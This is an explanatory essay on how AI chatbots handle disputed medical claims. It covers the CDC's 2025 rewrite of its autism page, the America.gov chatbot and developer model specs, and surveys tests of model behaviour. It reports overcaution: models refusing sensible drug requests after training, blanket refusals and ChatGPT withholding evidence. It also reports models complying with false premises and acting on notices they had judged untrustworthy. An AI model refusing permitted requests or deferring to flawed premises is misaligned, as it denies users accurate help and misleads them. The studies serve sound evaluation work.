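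Other research is more favourable to moderation. *Auditing the impact of social media's policy shift on anti-vaccine discourse* cites studies in which labels made misinformation less believable and fact-checks weakened false beliefs. It also cites evidence that banning accounts disrupted the spread of misinformation, and the worry that users then moved to platforms with weaker rules. Some of the experts the Oversight Board consulted said the amount of misinformation on Meta's platforms fell substantially after removals began. The Facebook study supports them on the number of posts, but not on how much attention the remaining posts received.

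Neither the Facebook study nor the Twitter study measured what people believed, whether they were vaccinated or whether they fell ill, so we can't tell from them whether removal saved lives. The evidence on trust is even weaker. Meta's request to the Board cites a warning from Britain's Royal Society that removing false content might undermine public trust. People the Board consulted in North America feared that inconsistent removals would seem to confirm conspiracy theories. These are reasonable predictions, but someone who argues that censorship destroyed trust in vaccines needs better evidence than predictions.

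### A private answer, repeated millions of times

Facebook's moderators could remove a post, make it less prominent, or attach a label that few people read. A chatbot can fit its answer to the user. It can tell a 17-year-old boy that about 1 in 9,400 boys of his age reportedly developed myocarditis after a second Pfizer dose, and tell his grandmother that the risk is much smaller for her. It can also ask whether the user has symptoms. Only one person sees the answer, so it does not spread the way the *Chicago Tribune* headline did. These differences reduce the risk of discussing a claim that may be false.

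Nobody else sees a false answer in a private conversation unless the user shares it, so other people can't challenge it as they could a false post on Facebook.

A thousand doctors who judge a new warning separately will make different mistakes, some of which will cancel out, but a popular model may give much the same answer to a million people and can make the same mistake every time. In the simplest case, this does not change the threshold, because a million people asking makes both *F* and *M* a million times larger and leaves *F*/(*F* + *M*) the same. Repetition does make it more valuable to estimate *F* and *M* correctly and to correct an error quickly.

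The threshold does change when the harm grows faster than the number of people who receive the answer. One unvaccinated child in a well-vaccinated town adds little to the danger of measles, but a few hundred can sustain an outbreak. Suppose a false alarm about a vaccine does nine times as much harm as a missed warning when one doctor gives it to one family. If giving it to every family in town triples the harm per family, the ratio becomes 27 to 1, and the threshold for advising against the vaccine rises from 90% to 96%.

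Missed warnings can also be more harmful when a model repeats the same answer to many people. If a model had told every woman who asked in 2021 that the vaccine could not have delayed her period, fewer of them might have reported it, and researchers would have had less reason to investigate. A model can instead tell users how to report a suspected reaction, even when the product is very unlikely to have caused it.

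## When official positions change or conflict with the evidence

The simplest way for a model to handle medical dissent is to defer to health authorities and repeat what they say. A model following this rule would call a vaccine safe for as long as the CDC did and mention a drug's side effect once the FDA had added it to the label. It would never have to judge a study or choose a threshold.

### The case for deference

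Health authorities can see evidence that users cannot. The FDA pooled 126 trials to examine the link between GLP-1 drugs and NAION, a form of optic nerve damage. Researchers could dismiss the false signal about the vaccine Menactra only by reading patients' charts, which a chatbot cannot access even if it can read every published paper.

Authorities also have a better record than their critics. Nine of the ten signals from vaccine surveillance were spurious, so a model that sided with the official position each time would have been right nine times. It would have been right about up to 12 of Venning's 19 poorly supported anecdotes.

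Deference is also predictable. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that clear rules in general make a model's behavior easier to predict, violations easier to spot, and the model harder to manipulate. A user with twenty alarming papers can't argue a model out of an official position if the model doesn't weigh papers. Consumer Reports suggests a looser version of the rule to patients, advising them to tell a chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and reputable journals.

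A familiar weakness of deferring to officials is that they can be slow to act on evidence. The FDA took 27 months to require a warning about NAION, and it changed the Vioxx label 22 months after receiving the VIGOR results. A model that deferred to the FDA would have been just as late. But in both cases the FDA's position was getting closer to the evidence, so the model's answers would eventually have improved.

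Deferring to officials fails much more badly when they move away from the evidence. An AI model that repeated the South African government's position around 2000 would have encouraged people with HIV to doubt the drugs that could keep them alive. Americans faced a milder version of this problem in November 2025.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years the CDC told parents on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. Science Feedback's *There is no evidence that vaccines cause autism* describes how, after a small edit to the page, the activist group ICAN announced that the agency had "capitulated", although the CDC still told readers there was no link.

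On 19 November 2025 the CDC replaced the text with a new version, *Autism and Vaccines*. In it, the agency called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" and argued that research had not ruled out infant vaccines as a possible cause. It also said that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed above the new text with an asterisk. In a footnote, the CDC explained that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, a Republican and physician. Cassidy had backed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary only after Kennedy promised to leave such statements on the site. Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*, reported in July that Cassidy would support Erica Schwartz,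 the nominee for CDC director, after further changes to the statement. By September the agency had changed the footnote but not its main claims.

| Date | The CDC's main claim | Footnote to the heading |
|---|---|---|
| Before 19 November 2025 | Studies have shown no link | None |
| April 2026 | Studies have not ruled out a link with infant vaccines | The heading remains because of a Senate agreement |
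| September 2026 | The same | Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism |

A model that followed the CDC could therefore quote the heading or the text beneath it and give a parent opposite answers.

The government cited the Data Quality Act as its reason for the change. The act requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish. According to the new text, agencies had spread the old statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy. A spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, called the revision a "common-sense update" in keeping with "gold standard science". HHS also promised a comprehensive assessment of the causes of autism.

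Critics replied at once. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said that since 1998 researchers in seven countries had conducted more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people and found no link between vaccines and autism. Cassidy called any statement that vaccines cause autism "wrong" and "irresponsible". Vaccinate Your Family objected in *VYF's Statement on the Vaccines and Autism CDC Webpage* that the agency had abandoned decades of research while measles and whooping cough were spreading. ASAN (2025), a group run by autistic people, called the new claims lies and warned that frightened parents might not vaccinate their children.

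### What the new text gets right and wrong

The CDC has a point about individual vaccines. The statement "vaccines do not cause autism" covers every vaccine, but researchers have not tested each one separately. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Government-funded reviewers reached the same conclusion in 2014 and 2021.

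They have, however, tested the reasons people gave for suspecting them. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025) recounts how suspicion moved from MMR to thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, then to aluminium salts, which strengthen the immune response, and to the number of vaccines. Studies of each idea found no association with autism. A model can reasonably be a little less certain about an individual infant vaccine than about MMR, but it has no good reason to think any of them causes autism.

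The demand that studies rule out any link at all is also impossible to meet, because studies can only limit how large the risk might be. For MMR, the larger Danish study made an average increase in risk above about 2% unlikely. Parents need to know that limit, but the CDC did not give one for any vaccine.

The agency also applied uneven standards. It faulted the MMR studies for being observational, although doctors cannot ethically withhold the vaccine from children to run a randomised trial. It complained that the studies overlooked vulnerable children, although researchers had separately studied children with an autistic sibling. Yet it cited a 2014 study as one reason to suspect aluminium, even though that study only compared national trends in autism with trends in vaccine ingredients, without linking either to individual children. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor at the University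 of Pennsylvania, called this "the weakest form of epidemiological evidence".

The most misleading number on the CDC's page is a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. The CDC took it from the supplementary results of a study of more than 1.2 million Danish children, co-written by Anders Hviid. The study's main results showed no association between aluminium in vaccines and autism. The 67% figure rested on few cases, and the journal's editor noted that the study's secondary analyses made over 540 comparisons. As with Bendectin and cataracts, chance alone would produce some alarming results. About 27 of 540 independent tests would be significant at the usual 5% level, roughly half of them suggesting harm.

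### When an official change is evidence

An official statement is normally evidence because officials base it on data. Suppose an agency warns about 80% of the real harms it examines and 4% of the imaginary ones. Its warning then has a likelihood ratio of 20, enough to raise the probability that a harm is real from 1% to about 17%. If political appointees would publish the same warning whether or not the harm was real, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%.

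The CDC's revision looks much more like the second kind of warning. An expert named Halladay told ABC17 News that HHS administrators had supplied the text and that none of the agency's scientists had vetted it. Former CDC leaders and current officials also told reporters that career staff had not taken part. The new text contained no new study showing that vaccines cause autism.

One did not appear soon afterwards either. Kennedy missed a deadline for definitive answers about the causes of autism, according to PhillyVoice's *Kennedy's quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls as Trump orders baseless changes* (2026). In August 2026 President Trump ordered changes to childhood vaccination and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism, but Kennedy's research had yet to produce evidence for that claim, Seitz and Armour reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders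 Baseless Changes* (2026). Kennedy kept making claims about autism and vaccines on television that Yandell, McDonald and colleagues judged false, misleading or baseless in *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (2026).

In its November 2026 warning about GLP-1 drugs, the FDA explained which trials and patient records it had used, unlike the CDC on its page about vaccines and autism. A model should have raised its estimate of the risk to eyesight after reading the FDA's analysis, but it had almost no reason to raise its estimate of the chance that vaccines cause autism after reading the CDC's page.

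The CDC's word was not the only evidence for its old statement that "vaccines do not cause autism." Danish researchers had no need to protect American vaccination rates, and their results were available to anyone who distrusted the agency. Without such evidence, a defender of the revision would have a serious objection: the old statement deserves the same suspicion, because officials might have made it to keep vaccination rates up, whatever the data showed.

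A model still has to tell users the official position. A parent who asks in December 2026 may already have seen the CDC's page and would lose trust in a model that ignored it. The model can explain that the agency changed its wording in 2025 without new evidence of harm, and that large studies have found no link.

### Doctors look elsewhere

Many American paediatricians stopped deferring to the CDC. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, describes John Snyder, a paediatrician in Massachusetts who had relied on the agency for 30 years. He read its weekly outbreak reports, checked its advice for families travelling abroad and sent worried parents to its website. Within months of taking office, Kennedy dismissed every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory board and appointed replacements, some of them prominent vaccine sceptics. Snyder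 now calls the agency "a completely unreputable source of information".

Other paediatricians told Brown that they could no longer send families to the CDC, and some began writing their own guidance. Health departments sidestepped the agency's vaccine advice too. ABC17 News pointed families to the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and several autism organisations, and to the health authorities of Canada, Mexico, the UK and other European countries.

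Snyder's verdict is understandable but too broad for a model to adopt. The appointees' rewriting of the autism page did not make the CDC's older research wrong, and the agency's count of measles cases may still be the best available. A model should judge the agency's statements one at a time and be more suspicious on subjects where political appointees have overruled or bypassed its scientists.

### A chatbot limited to official sources

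The White House put a strict form of deference into practice on 29 September 2026 by launching America.gov, a chatbot described as answering "only from official government sources". Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, reports that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

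On the same day, Kennedy told a conference that AI could offer patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor" and free them from "medical tyranny". He argued that a model might contradict officials who told people that a vaccine prevents transmission. America.gov was poorly suited to that role, since a chatbot that draws only on government sources can hardly provide an independent check on official advice.

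In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a physician and epidemiologist who reports for CBS News, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. She found that it got some things right and others wrong. Mixed results are to be expected because the quality of an answer depends on which document the chatbot retrieves, and federal websites hold decades of sound research alongside the revised autism page.

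America.gov sometimes followed the sound documents rather than the president's claims. Trump had said in August that the United States was "requiring 72 jabs" for children. Legum found that America.gov contradicted this, explaining that the CDC issues guidance to clinicians and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections.

Its answers were inconsistent, however. On launch day it correctly told users that grocery prices had not fallen sharply, then refused the question that afternoon, and by evening was answering similar questions again. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users got answers to political questions while others got refusals. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) mentions speculation that the administration had interfered. Randomness in a model's output could explain why two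 users got different answers, but it is less likely to explain why a whole group of answers disappeared within hours.

Those refusals concerned prices and elections, but health answers face the same risk. When the CDC changed its page, a paediatrician could keep giving parents the old advice, but an administrator who changes a chatbot's sources or settings can change its answer for every user the same day.

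### What developers tell their models

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude may therefore tell a parent that the CDC's new text is misleading. It may also tell a user that a drug is probably riskier than its label suggests, if the evidence supports it.

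Askell and Carlsmith's reasons for preferring judgement to rules apply well here. They worry that training a model on even a narrow rule can change its behaviour more widely. For example, a rule always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions might teach Claude to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Training a model to recite the CDC's positions could have the same effect. But Askell and Carlsmith also accept that firm rules make sense when the consequences of errors are severe or a model's judgement may not be reliable enough. A defender of deference could say that medical advice meets both conditions, and Anthropic leaves room for that view by reserving the right to give Claude more specific guidelines on medical advice.

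The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for the models behind ChatGPT, differed slightly. It put no topic off limits in itself, and models were to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Both tests count against a link between vaccines and autism, because most scientists reject it and the studies do not support it.

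The two tests can also conflict. At the end of 2000, the evidence made it slightly more likely than not that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, but few doctors or regulators accepted this. A model that followed Anthropic's wording would have told a patient about the VIGOR results and given a probability near 50%. Under OpenAI's wording, the answer would have depended on how much weight the model gave to acceptance by doctors and regulators. Acceptance is useful when a model can't assess the studies itself, but it usually lags behind the evidence, so a model that can assess them should give it less weight.

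OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It retired much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That brings its approach closer to Anthropic's. Honesty remains a central value, but it doesn't by itself determine how far a model should trust a regulator.

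Written rules are weak evidence of what users see. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that their models do not always behave as intended. Businesses that build products on a model can also add their own instructions. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec let them override many defaults, so a company could restrict its chatbot to a chosen set of sources, much as America.gov's developers did.

### Other ways to decide whom to trust

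A model could compare the positions of several national authorities instead of following one. Doing so would have shown that the CDC's revision was an outlier, and in early 2026 it would have alerted an American user that Britain had already revised its information on semaglutide and NAION.

Agreement between authorities can be weaker evidence than it appears. If five agencies are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority of them will be right about 99% of the time. But if all five rely on the same flawed trial, the majority will be right no more often than any one of them. Agencies read the same journals and often receive the same data from the same company, so they tend to miss the same harms. For example, no regulator took rofecoxib off the market in 2001. Agencies can also disagree for good reasons, since a vaccine worth giving to every child in one country may not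 be worth giving where the disease is rare.

Systematic reviews provide some protection against political interference. Reviewers search for all the relevant studies, judge them by stated criteria and grade the strength of the evidence, so readers can see how they reached their conclusion. But a review takes a long time and cannot include trials that a company has hidden, as Merck's critics discovered. Reviewers also often conclude that the evidence is "insufficient", which is easy to misuse. The CDC cited three such conclusions about the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccines as grounds for suspicion, but they meant only that the reviewers had too few good studies of the question. Someone who wanted to reassure parents could just as wrongly present "insufficient" evidence as proof of safety.

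The last option is for the model to weigh the evidence itself. Only a model that did this could have warned about rofecoxib at the end of 2000, when Merck and most regulators were still defending the drug or waiting for more data. It could also distinguish an official change that came with 126 trials from one that came with none.

It is also the hardest approach for the model to carry out, however. The CDC's autism page has numbered references, exact doses and a statistically significant result from a very large study. A model that read only that page could easily conclude that aluminium in vaccines may well cause autism. To avoid this, it would have to find the Danish study, read its main results and notice how many comparisons it made. A user can cause the same problem by pasting in five alarming papers and leaving out fifty reassuring ones. And when a model misreads a study, the user has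 no official page to check the answer against.

Assessing the evidence directly is therefore most useful as a check on authority. If the main regulators and recent reviews agree, a model will rarely do better by overruling them based on its own reading of a few papers. If they disagree, or one of them reverses its position without new data, the model should read the underlying studies before repeating anyone's conclusion.

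## How current models handle disputed health claims

A model asked about a disputed danger can err by accepting a false claim or by dismissing a true one. Tests can show which error a model makes, regardless of its developer's written rules, but most researchers have looked for the first. Many of the tests also used old models. The newest models tested below are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, and both companies have since released stronger ones.

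### Leading questions to chatbots

In February 2025 Nicholas Tiller's team asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 10 questions on each of five subjects. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* says the team called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The team also looked for false balance. HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that two experts rated the 250 answers and found 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

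The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list. A chatbot given such a prompt has to either challenge the question or come up with items for the list.

Tiller's team acknowledged that its leading prompts may have made problems look more common than they are, so these results don't show that half of all health answers are bad. Newer chatbots may also do better. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a study of advice about a wrist injury, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers, but in none of the 11 from ChatGPT 5.5. However, no errors in 11 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to 24%, and wrist cartilage attracts little of the misinformation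 that surrounds disputed health claims.

Tiller's test can detect a chatbot that is too credulous, but it would seldom detect one that is too dismissive. The prompts resembled common misinformation, and the correct answers to the closed questions followed the scientific consensus, so a chatbot that rebutted every unorthodox claim would have done very well.

### False claims in medical language

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a much larger test in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they gave models three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary medical advice. Mount Sinai, where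 the team is based, reports that the study used nine models and more than a million prompts, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that the models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in hospital notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. Medical wording probably explains only part of that gap, because people have often rebutted well-known Reddit myths online, while nobody had written about the recommendations the researchers invented for the hospital notes.

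Omar's team also varied the argument that accompanied a claim, which is a better test of wording. Acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when the prompt added that many people supported the claim, and rose when it added that a senior clinician had confirmed it.

A model that trusts a confident medical voice can accept false claims or dismiss true ones. It might give too much weight to a company's defence of a drug like rofecoxib, and too little to women who reported late periods on social media in 2021. Every claim Omar's team planted was false, so they could detect only misplaced trust.

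A model can also repeat a falsehood that it has the information to reject. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models requests that treated one drug as two, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, turning down 21 of the 50.

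In earlier work the same models had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly, so they had the relevant knowledge. GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason when Chen and colleagues told them they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first. These are old models, and the requests were deliberately absurd. But a user who asks why a drug is so dangerous also assumes that it is, and an overly agreeable model may supply reasons without checking whether the assumption is true.

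### Evidence that contradicts what a model knows

A user may also paste in a study that conflicts with what the model learned in training. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* with 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical research. Each question was about whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome, and came with the randomised trials that answered it.

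Mo and colleagues then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the trials, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. They used a made-up word such as "blirbex", a real medicine for something else, an object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. They gave the resulting 809 questions to nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could always answer "uncertain".

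The models often doubted the strange treatments when they were not shown the trials, but once shown them, they mostly gave the answer that the original evidence supported, even when the treatment was mustard gas. In up to 80% of their written reasoning about dangerous substances, the models gave no sign that anything was wrong. Telling them to be sceptical helped only a little, and even then no model chose "uncertain" more than 13 percentage points more often for the altered questions than for the originals.

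Bayes' rule shows why the same trial should not have the same effect on every claim. Suppose a trial reports a benefit 80% of the time when a treatment works and 5% of the time when it does not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 16. A positive result would raise a new drug's chance of working from 10% to 64%. It would raise mustard gas's chance from one in a million to about 16 in a million, and a reader should suspect that somebody had tampered with the paper. The models reasonably followed the evidence on "blirbex", which could have been a new drug, but they were wrong to treat mustard gas in much the same way.

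The models' answers are partly defensible because the questions began with words like "Given these studies", which a model could take as asking only what the studies showed. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually be faithful to the documents they receive. But a patient who pastes in a paper and asks whether a treatment works probably wants more than a summary of it. For medical dissent, the finding suggests that someone could lead a model to a false conclusion by supplying a fabricated trial, or perhaps just a one-sided selection of real ones.

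### When the accepted answer changes

Models also need to give up old positions when better evidence arrives. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to recommendations in clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The models then wrote new recommendations, which another model graded.

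The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases, gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6%, and included everything important about the change in 77.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B recognised the change in 90.8% of cases and included everything important about it in 58.5%.

Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers, which explains little of this shortfall. More often it left out a detail or a condition, or misstated how strong the new advice was or which patients it covered. Two clinicians reviewed a sample with extra difficult cases and judged 61 of 144 incomplete answers clinically wrong.

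A model that copied the newest guideline perfectly would get full marks on Zeng and colleagues' test. Copying the newest guideline is usually desirable, but it would have led a model to adopt the CDC's revised text on vaccines and autism in November 2025. The test measures whether models can follow a change in guidance, not whether they can judge if the change is justified.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) came closer to testing dissent that later proved right. It used 512 medical questions on which Cochrane reviewers had changed their verdict as new research appeared. One concerned long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. In 2011 the reviewers wanted better studies, and by 2019 they thought the drugs might help a little. Eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, had to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information"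 without seeing any studies. They gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time.

GPT-4o's 39.4% is only weak evidence that it favored outdated verdicts. A model that picked at random among the three answers would choose the outdated one 33% of the time, and a model that always answered "not enough information" would do so 46% of the time (237 of 512), because that was the most common old verdict. None of the eight models did well on the current verdicts either, so they may have lacked information about many of the reviews.

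Most of the changes are also modest. A reviewer who moves from "not enough information" to "supported" has not admitted that a critic was right about a hidden danger. The 512 questions do not single out disputes like the one over rofecoxib in 2000, when anyone who warned about the drug was contradicting its manufacturer and regulators.

Models also recall past medical guidelines poorly, which makes old disputes hard to test. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) asked models what guidelines from particular past years had recommended. They were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. A model that cannot recall what doctors advised in 2001 may struggle to judge whether a critic was being reasonable that year.

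### Models as moderators

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), who work at eBay, tested directly whether a company can change how a model moderates content by giving it new instructions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B whether to remove or allow each of 500 health claims that had already received labels such as "true" or "false". They then repeated the test with a permissive policy, which told the models to remove only claims that contradict established science, and with a strict one, which told them to remove anything without clear mainstream support.

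Barreto and colleagues counted how often each model reversed its earlier decisions when given a permissive or a strict policy. Under the permissive policy, Llama allowed 69.4% of the claims it had previously removed, and Mistral allowed 80.0%. Under the strict policy, Mistral removed 67.4% of the claims it had previously allowed, but Llama removed only 10.2%.

Llama's 10.2% looks like extreme rigidity, but the measure has a serious flaw. It counts every unchanged decision as a failure to follow the policy, although many of the claims that Llama left up were true, and the strict policy permits true claims with mainstream support. It also counts a false claim as a success if the model starts allowing it under the permissive policy, which still bans claims that contradict established science. Separating the true claims from the false ones gives a more useful picture:

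| Change in the model's decisions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive policy: true claims newly allowed | 76.7% | 92.0% |
| Permissive policy: false claims newly allowed | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| Strict policy: false claims newly removed | 17.2% | 82.9% |
| Strict policy: true claims newly removed | 6.1% | 63.2% |

Each percentage is a share of the claims on which the model had first made the opposite decision. The permissive policy restored many of the true claims that the models had removed, but also most of the false ones. Under the strict policy, Mistral removed 82.9% of the false claims it had first allowed, but also 63.2% of the true ones. It was only 1.3 times as likely to remove a false claim as a true one (82.9 ÷ 63.2), so a new removal was very weak evidence that a claim was false.

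Both models are small and old, and a stronger one would probably separate true claims from false ones better. Still, the table shows that telling a model to be strict or permissive can mostly change how many claims it removes, without making it much better at choosing which to remove.

*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of cancer posts on Reddit, also measured both errors. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash each caught 98% of the misinformation in 390 posts that people had labelled. Their F1 scores were both about 0.89. F1 combines recall (*R*), the share of misinformation that a model catches, with precision (*P*), the share of its flags that are correct:

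F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.89 imply a precision of about 0.82. If the F1 score refers to the misinformation posts, as it usually does in such studies, roughly 18% of the posts the models flagged were legitimate. That share would be higher on a forum with less misinformation. Recall alone would make the models look nearly perfect, because it doesn't count legitimate posts flagged by mistake.

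### Sceptical users

A user's doubts are not evidence about a vaccine, so they should change at most the tone of a model's answer. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) found that three small open models did not shift towards false balance when users sounded sceptical about climate change, vaccine safety or evolution. On climate, Llama 3.1 8B used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones. Qwen 2.5 7B became somewhat more assertive but softened its tone, and Mistral 7B barely changed.

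On vaccines, however, sceptical users made Llama slightly weaker at rebutting myths. After five rounds of growing pressure over climate change, Llama asserted basic facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly, a change that a test with one question per conversation would have missed.

Cheon measured these shifts mainly by counting certain kinds of phrases, which only roughly captures what an answer conveys. The study also covered only settled science, where asserting the consensus more strongly under pressure seems desirable. If a model had done the same with a patient who doubted rofecoxib in 2001, it would have become more confident when it should have re-examined the VIGOR results.

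In a more recent test, from October 2026, staff at a University of Pennsylvania research centre asked ChatGPT questions that a parent hesitant about the measles vaccine might ask (Ross, 2026, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*). ChatGPT recommended vaccination, explained that the best evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism, and said what each ingredient was for. When the staff asked what they could tell a doctor to support a decision not to vaccinate, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help prepare questions.

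They also asked ChatGPT for key papers showing the health risks of the MMR vaccine. Its reply included a promise to separate papers on real adverse effects from papers that later research had contradicted, but listed no papers.

ChatGPT refused a request that had a good answer, though Ross presents this as not taking the bait. The vaccine has documented side effects, and ChatGPT mentioned one of them, rare seizures with fever, when the staff asked for help persuading a sceptical relative. A parent who wanted to read the evidence would have received none and might have concluded that ChatGPT was hiding something. The test was informal and too small to show how often this happens, but it showed ChatGPT withholding true information, a fault that a count of false statements would miss.

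### What extra suspicion costs

The obvious remedy for overly credulous models is to warn them. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy in a way that also revealed its drawback. The researchers wrote 196 false notices about payments, logins and schedules, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. A model first rated how credible a notice was, then received a request to act on it, along with simulated tools for doing so.

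The models often acted on notices they had just rated untrustworthy, carrying out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of them, depending on the model. Asking for a rating offered some protection, since harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average when Kanaan and colleagues omitted this step. A health chatbot might similarly call a rumour doubtful and then help a user act on it, though the researchers did not ask the models about medicine.

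A simple warning about misinformation had these effects:

| Model | Acted on false notices | Acted on genuine notices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

With Gemini, the warning prevented 22 harmful actions for every 100 false notices but blocked 41 proper actions for every 100 genuine notices. If the two kinds of notice were equally common, the warning would be worthwhile only if a harmful action was at least 1.9 times (41 ÷ 22) as bad as a missed proper one. If only one notice in ten was false, a harmful action would have to be about 17 times as bad. The trade-off was much better with Gemma 2 27B, where the warning prevented 20 harmful actions and blocked 7 proper ones.

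Retraining can have a similar drawback. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of refusing illogical drug requests. In a new test on cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini then refused 100% of such requests and Llama refused 99%. But of 20 sensible requests, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled only 15 and Llama only 12. Chen and colleagues say the training did not cause excessive refusal, partly because the models explained themselves and kept their scores on general knowledge tests. Refusing a quarter or two fifths of sensible requests still seems excessive, although 20 requests are too few to measure the rate precisely.

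### How a model that rejects everything would score

MediPhi, one of the models in Omar's study, accepted none of the false medical claims. Dennstädt explains that it refused to answer almost every question, so its perfect score for resisting misinformation doesn't measure its judgement.

*CLINIC* (2025), a test of health models in several languages, includes questions in which a supposed doctor or layperson states a belief and asks the model to agree. The instructions for writing these questions suggest pseudoscientific beliefs, such as crystals curing cancer or 5G radiation causing COVID-19. Agreeing with those would be a bad failure, but a model could avoid it by treating every unorthodox claim as false.

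The list also includes the belief that fluoride in water is a "brain toxin". In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that children whose drinking water contains more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre tend to have lower IQs. That is about twice the level recommended for American tap water, and the programme had too little data to judge the lower level. A good answer would distinguish between the two levels. A model that called the idea pseudoscience would pass the test but mislead the user.

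The table shows how a model that rejected everything would fare on several of these tests.

| Test | Score for rejecting everything | Would the test expose the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's study, as described by Mount Sinai | 0% of false claims accepted, a perfect result | No |
| *CLINIC*, questions about false beliefs | No agreement with false beliefs, a perfect result | No |
| Chen and colleagues, illogical requests | All 50 refused, a perfect result | Only through the separate 20 sensible requests |
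| *Beyond Binary Detection* | All misinformation caught | Yes, because it would flag every legitimate post |
| Mo and colleagues | Never misled by an altered trial | Yes, because it would fail every unaltered question |
| Kanaan and colleagues | No harmful actions | Yes, because it would take no proper ones |

The last three tests include true or legitimate material, so they can detect a model that rejects claims indiscriminately. But none of them focuses on warnings that officials first dismissed and later accepted. A model could pass all three by trusting whatever is already well established, and still dismiss a new drug warning that turns out to be true.

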